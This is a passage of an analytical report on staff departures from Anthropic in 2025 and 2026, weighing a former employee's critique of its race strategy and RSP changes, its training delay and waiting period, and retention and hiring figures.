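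Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be justified even if Anthropic has an incentive to feel it. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a new reason to worry. Zarkesh therefore needs evidence that rivals are more trustworthy than his former colleagues believe. His best example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so show how fast pretraining is improving. Labs guard these figures closely, and he called their release "a true olive branch". He conceded that OpenAI may prefer a slowdown based on perplexity because it would do well under one, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can cause.

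*顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, noted that Amodei's essay of 30 November included a single approving sentence about OpenAI's disclosure. It also reported that Zarkesh wished Amodei and Altman would spend more time talking. The headline accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, but Zarkesh's letter is milder and describes people whose sincerity makes a certain mistake hard to notice.

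Some evidence counts against Zarkesh's view of cooperation between labs. Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's September call to slow down on the day he published it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Mutual suspicion has evidently not stopped the labs from making joint declarations, but Zarkesh is worried about a much harder kind of agreement, a limit that would require one of them to give up its lead.

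### His examples against the documents

Zarkesh describes Anthropic's strategy as moving through three stages. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally it came to see progress towards RSI as desirable. He joined seven months after Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier, so he knows the first two stages secondhand but could observe the third himself. Amodei's public position is more cautious than the one Zarkesh describes. He wrote in September that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Either the leadership's view changed at about the time Zarkesh left, or staff understood the goal differently from how Amodei later presented it.

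His stronger example is the RSP. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer.

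Zarkesh's claim that safety policy gave way to competitive pressure is therefore close to Anthropic's own explanation. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this applies only while it has a significant lead. That policy is defensible if pausing alone would let a more reckless developer take the lead. But it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, which is when Zarkesh expects people to cut corners. He was working at Anthropic when it made the change, but he supports his point with GovAI's public analysis and doesn't describe the internal debate.

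Zarkesh's other example has less support. Zero data retention is an arrangement under which an AI provider does not store what business customers send to its models or what the models send back. Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic had decided to drop it and then reversed the decision. He counts this as a safety policy giving way to competition, presumably because stored conversations help a company detect misuse, while corporate customers want confidentiality and can switch providers. He mentions the reversal in half a sentence and links to a trade publication, not to anything Anthropic wrote. Privacy is also a good reason to keep zero retention, so the example shows commercial pressure overriding safety only if Anthropic had judged that it needed the data and gave in to protect sales.

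His largest claims, none of which he quantifies, go well beyond what he could have observed. He believes Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier, by adding pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on RSI, and by helping China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also blames the company's hawkish views for holding back international cooperation.

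Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) supports the direction of the first claim, suggesting that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. The size of the effect depends on what the same researchers and investors would have done if Anthropic had not existed, and a former infrastructure lead knows little more about that than an outsider does. The distillation claim has a similar problem. Chinese developers could have copied other American models, so Anthropic contributed only to the extent that Claude was more useful to distill from than the next best model.

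### What Anthropic did to slow down

Zarkesh gave Anthropic more credit than most critics do. He praised its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and the precedents it had set for transparency. He also named three recent "unilateral sacrifices": embedding outside evaluators, delaying the next pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. All three count against his claim that Anthropic rarely makes decisions that risk its lead, though he left before Anthropic announced any of them.

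Amodei (2026) set out the company's position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He admitted "a real tension" in the race to the top, because the leading company has the most influence on its rivals but also accelerates the field. He said that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

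Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety induces others to race on both. He also noted Amodei's concession that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That concession matters a good deal to Zarkesh's argument, because if Anthropic could have most of its influence from second place, falling behind would be less of a disaster, and it could take less to justify risking the lead.

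The largest measure was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the pause that summer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

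Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true commercially, but the safety benefit of the delay looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the effect.

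The waiting period did better in the same modelling. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These forecasts are about systems that don't exist yet, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence, but the comparison between the two measures is useful.

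Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum. The gap is easy to understand, because no company would lose its lead under a rule that binds everyone. It is also roughly consistent with Zarkesh's argument, which implies that Anthropic will make sacrifices alone, but much smaller ones than it thinks safety requires.

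### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A year earlier, Joe Carlsmith had announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was giving up a research post at a grant-making foundation to join Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

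Carlsmith was at least as worried as the people who have since left. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence. People with nearly the same fears reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much one person's presence changes.

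Whether leaving does any good depends heavily on the job. Zarkesh built infrastructure that helped other researchers work faster. If he was right about Anthropic's effect on the world, his work was adding to the harm, and leaving at least ended his contribution, even if the company soon replaced him. Carlsmith's job gave him a say in how Claude behaves, which he could not have had from outside. When a safety researcher resigns, the models may become a little less safe while development continues at the same pace. Benton avoided most of that loss by moving to METR, which has access to Anthropic, but METR can employ only a small fraction of the people Bengio was addressing. If all of them followed Bengio's advice, the labs would lose the staff most likely to argue for the next delay.

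Staying at Anthropic can also bias a person's judgement. Carlsmith recognised that owning Anthropic shares would give him a conflict of interest, but decided to accept them for the time being and keep the question under review. Zarkesh's account suggests that colleagues may be a stronger influence than money, since he was surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases. He then spent three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists. They have biases too, so his greater certainty after leaving is not proof that his judgement is now unbiased.

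Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race by itself, and Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In both cases, insiders would have to reach a conclusion that would make them lose their work, their standing among friends and, for many, a fortune. Staff who stay on those terms could write down now what evidence would make them leave, and show it to someone outside the company.

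## Moves to other labs, start-ups, government and universities

Other people left Anthropic without publicly criticizing it. Some announced a new job, and others said only that they had left. Press reports have sometimes listed these departures alongside the resignations in protest, as if they were part of the same movement.

### The departures of early 2026

Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, announced in early February 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI as head of preparedness, in charge of getting the company ready for severe risks from its own models. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "high" risk for cybersecurity.

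In his post, which VKTR quoted, Scandinaro wrote that AI's potential benefits were great and "so are the risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He added that there was a lot of work to do and "not much time to do it". His warning was about as grave as Sharma's, but it concerned AI in general, and he was explaining why his new job mattered.

His move to OpenAI is harder to interpret than what he said. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and five years later he, a safety specialist, left Anthropic for OpenAI. He may have thought OpenAI needed him more, which would be consistent with thinking highly of Anthropic. He may also have thought the two labs were about equally careful, or just wanted the more senior post.

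Harsh Mehta, a senior research scientist, and Behnam Neyshabur, who led a team working on scientific reasoning in AI, said they were leaving to "start something new". Their company, Mirendil, aims to use AI to speed up research in fields such as biology and materials science. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reported that they were negotiating to raise $175 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Their stated reason is easy to believe, since the company continues Neyshabur's work at Anthropic and investors were ready to fund it. It doesn't rule out concern about AI risk, which Anthropic's founders also had when they started their own AI company.

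The two men left to found a company. The Decoder dates their departures to December 2025, at least five weeks before Sharma resigned. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* reported that they announced their departures in the week before his resignation, and mentioned them in its story about him as further recent exits of senior figures. Readers of that story could easily conclude, wrongly, that all three left together over safety.

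### Short stays

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent about six months at Anthropic. When he left OpenAI in August 2024, he wrote on X that he was joining Anthropic to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He had left Anthropic by early February 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company was sad he was leaving but would "fully support his decision to pursue new opportunities". Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year* noted that Schulman had given no public reason and that his X profile still described him as having recently joined.

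Fortune (2025) reported, from two unnamed people with firsthand knowledge, that John Schulman was joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She planned to call it Thinking Machines Lab, according to Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, and had already recruited several of Schulman's former OpenAI colleagues. He may have moved to work with them again, or because he was disappointed with the alignment work he had come to Anthropic to do. His silence about leaving Anthropic is noticeable because he had been so open about leaving OpenAI, but it is consistent with either explanation.

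Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo, announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. He had left by 25 November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). If the six-month vesting rule that Coxon described also applied to Blomfield, he too left without owning any shares, in the same month the company listed. His early departure is not evidence about safety without a claim like Coxon's for it to support.

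Anthony Morris, who helped create the desktop version of the coding tool Claude Code, said in October 2026 that he had left Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Claude Code Desktop Developer Anthony Morris Says He Has Left Anthropic* (2026) reported that he linked the product to his belief that people can create things for themselves, which is a comment on the software rather than a judgment of the company.

### Founders and executives

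All seven of Anthropic's founders appear to have stayed. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, names Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders" as the first members of the company that will hold the founders' special voting share. OpenAI has had much less continuity. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, and Schulman, another co-founder, left that August.

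Anthropic's founders have more reason to stay than ordinary employees do. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the Long-Term Benefit Trust will run the company once enough founders leave, so a founder who resigned would give up a share of control as well as a job. A founder's resignation over safety would therefore be much stronger evidence of serious concern than a researcher's.

Few of the people who have left publicly were executives. Sharma, Benton and Zarkesh each led a team, and most of the others were researchers or engineers. They can describe the tests they ran and the mood among their colleagues, but they are less likely to have been present when the leadership weighed a launch date against a safety concern. Critics most want to know about that kind of decision. Until someone who took part in those decisions leaves and talks, outsiders will depend heavily on the founders' accounts.

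### Why a polite announcement is weak evidence

If Benton had never followed his friendly farewell with an essay, his exit would have looked much like Scandinaro's.

A leaver's next job can discourage criticism of Anthropic, as can contracts and shares. Someone who joins a competing lab and attacks Anthropic will sound as if they are promoting their new employer, and will soon have to answer for that employer's record. A start-up founder needs investors, who may ask former managers for a reference, and often hopes to hire former colleagues. Someone who moves into government may have to regulate Anthropic and will want to look impartial. A university post probably leaves the most freedom, since academics can build a career on criticism, but a professor may still want research funding from the labs or early access to their models.

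Three former employees, speaking anonymously, and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". Readers cannot tell what the three did at Anthropic or when they left, so their account deserves less weight than Zarkesh's signed letter. Still, it shows that public statements understate dissatisfaction.

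Leavers may also omit reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Some former employees told Nolan that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei contributed to the founders' exit from OpenAI. People change jobs because of pay, boredom, a difficult manager or a better idea, and few mention a difficult manager in a farewell post. It would be a mistake to read a courteous goodbye as a sign of either hidden alarm or endorsement.

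### Retention and hiring figures

The public cases amount to perhaps a dozen people, who could easily be unrepresentative of everyone who has left. The best-known figure for the wider workforce comes from a 2025 report on technology hiring by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which put Anthropic's retention rate at 80%, ahead of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

SignalFire calculated this retention rate by counting how many people hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year, as Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explained. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gave the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. Fortune (2025) described it as the rate for "employees hired over the last two years", which would be a more generous measure because someone hired last month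 has hardly had time to leave.

One in five of these early recruits therefore left within two years, which is a good record for the industry. Anthropic was also very small at the time. In a group of 200 recruits, its lead of two percentage points over DeepMind would amount to four people.

Other figures compare a company's hires with its departures. SignalFire found in the summer of 2025 that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, according to OODA Loop. A year later, Fortune (2026) published figures from Zeki, a research firm that tracks researchers and advanced engineers. Zeki put Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures in 2025 at 22 to 1.

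| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recruits still there after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% (DeepMind) | 64% | SignalFire |
| Engineers hired for each one lost, summer 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 | 2.07 | SignalFire, in OODA Loop |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (DeepMind) | 3 | Zeki, in Fortune |

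A ratio of this kind depends at least as much on hiring as on departures. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff and lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, although staff were equally likely to leave either company. Anthropic has been growing at something like the first company's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), drawing on the securities filing, reported that Anthropic's workforce rose from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

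Those headcounts and the two ratios give a rough estimate of how many people left in the same 21 months. The company grew by about 4,360 people. If it hired 22 people for each one it lost, about 210 left. If it hired only 2.68, about 2,600 left. Neither ratio covers the whole workforce or the whole period, and the higher estimate is hard to reconcile with 80% retention, so the actual number is probably much closer to 210. Even 210 would be many times the number of people who have publicly explained why they left.

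SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Differences in size account for some of this. If a lab with 4,000 engineers and a lab with 1,000 each lost 1% of their engineers to the other, 40 people would move one way and 10 the other, even if the labs were equally attractive. SignalFire said it expected some movement from DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team to "the hot new startup", but still found the scale striking.

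Zeki's newer data support the same conclusion. Of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. AI researchers clearly want to work at Anthropic. Some presumably join for its safety record, and others for the quality of its models or the prospect of valuable shares. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, which Zeki's researchers thought might have made it less appealing to scientists.

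The retention rate in SignalFire's report covers few of Anthropic's current staff. Even if everyone employed at the end of 2024 had stayed, they would make up less than a fifth of the workforce of September 2026. The investor Paul Kedrosky put the median length of service at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The median is that low mainly because of rapid hiring, not because people are quitting. If Kedrosky is right, about half the staff in November had joined since mid-February, so they had little or no experience of the company before it rewrote the RSP, and those who joined after the rewrite could not have resigned over it.

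### Why low turnover does not answer the critics

A low departure rate would count against the critics only if more staff would have left had the critics been right. Coxon's account implies that they would not have, because it gives staff who understand the danger a reason to keep working. Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith all expressed grave fears and stayed. Anthropic's defenders would say that people stay because it is the most responsible lab, which would also explain a low departure rate.

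Money gives employees a reason to stay, whatever they believe. Anthropic spent $1.9 billion more on stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which it attributed to its larger headcount. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has worried that such large rewards could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Interviewers have reportedly been asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he told them he would not be happy. The question may screen out some people who care mostly about money, though applicants can guess the answer the interviewer wants.

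Anthropic also has an ordinary business interest in low turnover. It told investors that "Talent is one of our most important advantages" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A firm could keep its talent by being careful with AI, but also by paying well and beating its competitors.

Growing companies lose people for many reasons, and competitors were making large offers, so a high departure rate would not prove the critics right either. Figures for particular teams would be more informative. If safety researchers began leaving much faster than product engineers after the RSP rewrite of February 2026, while pay for both groups rose at the same rate, commercial explanations would be less convincing. An embedded evaluator with access to staff records could make that comparison and ask the people who left quietly why they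 went.
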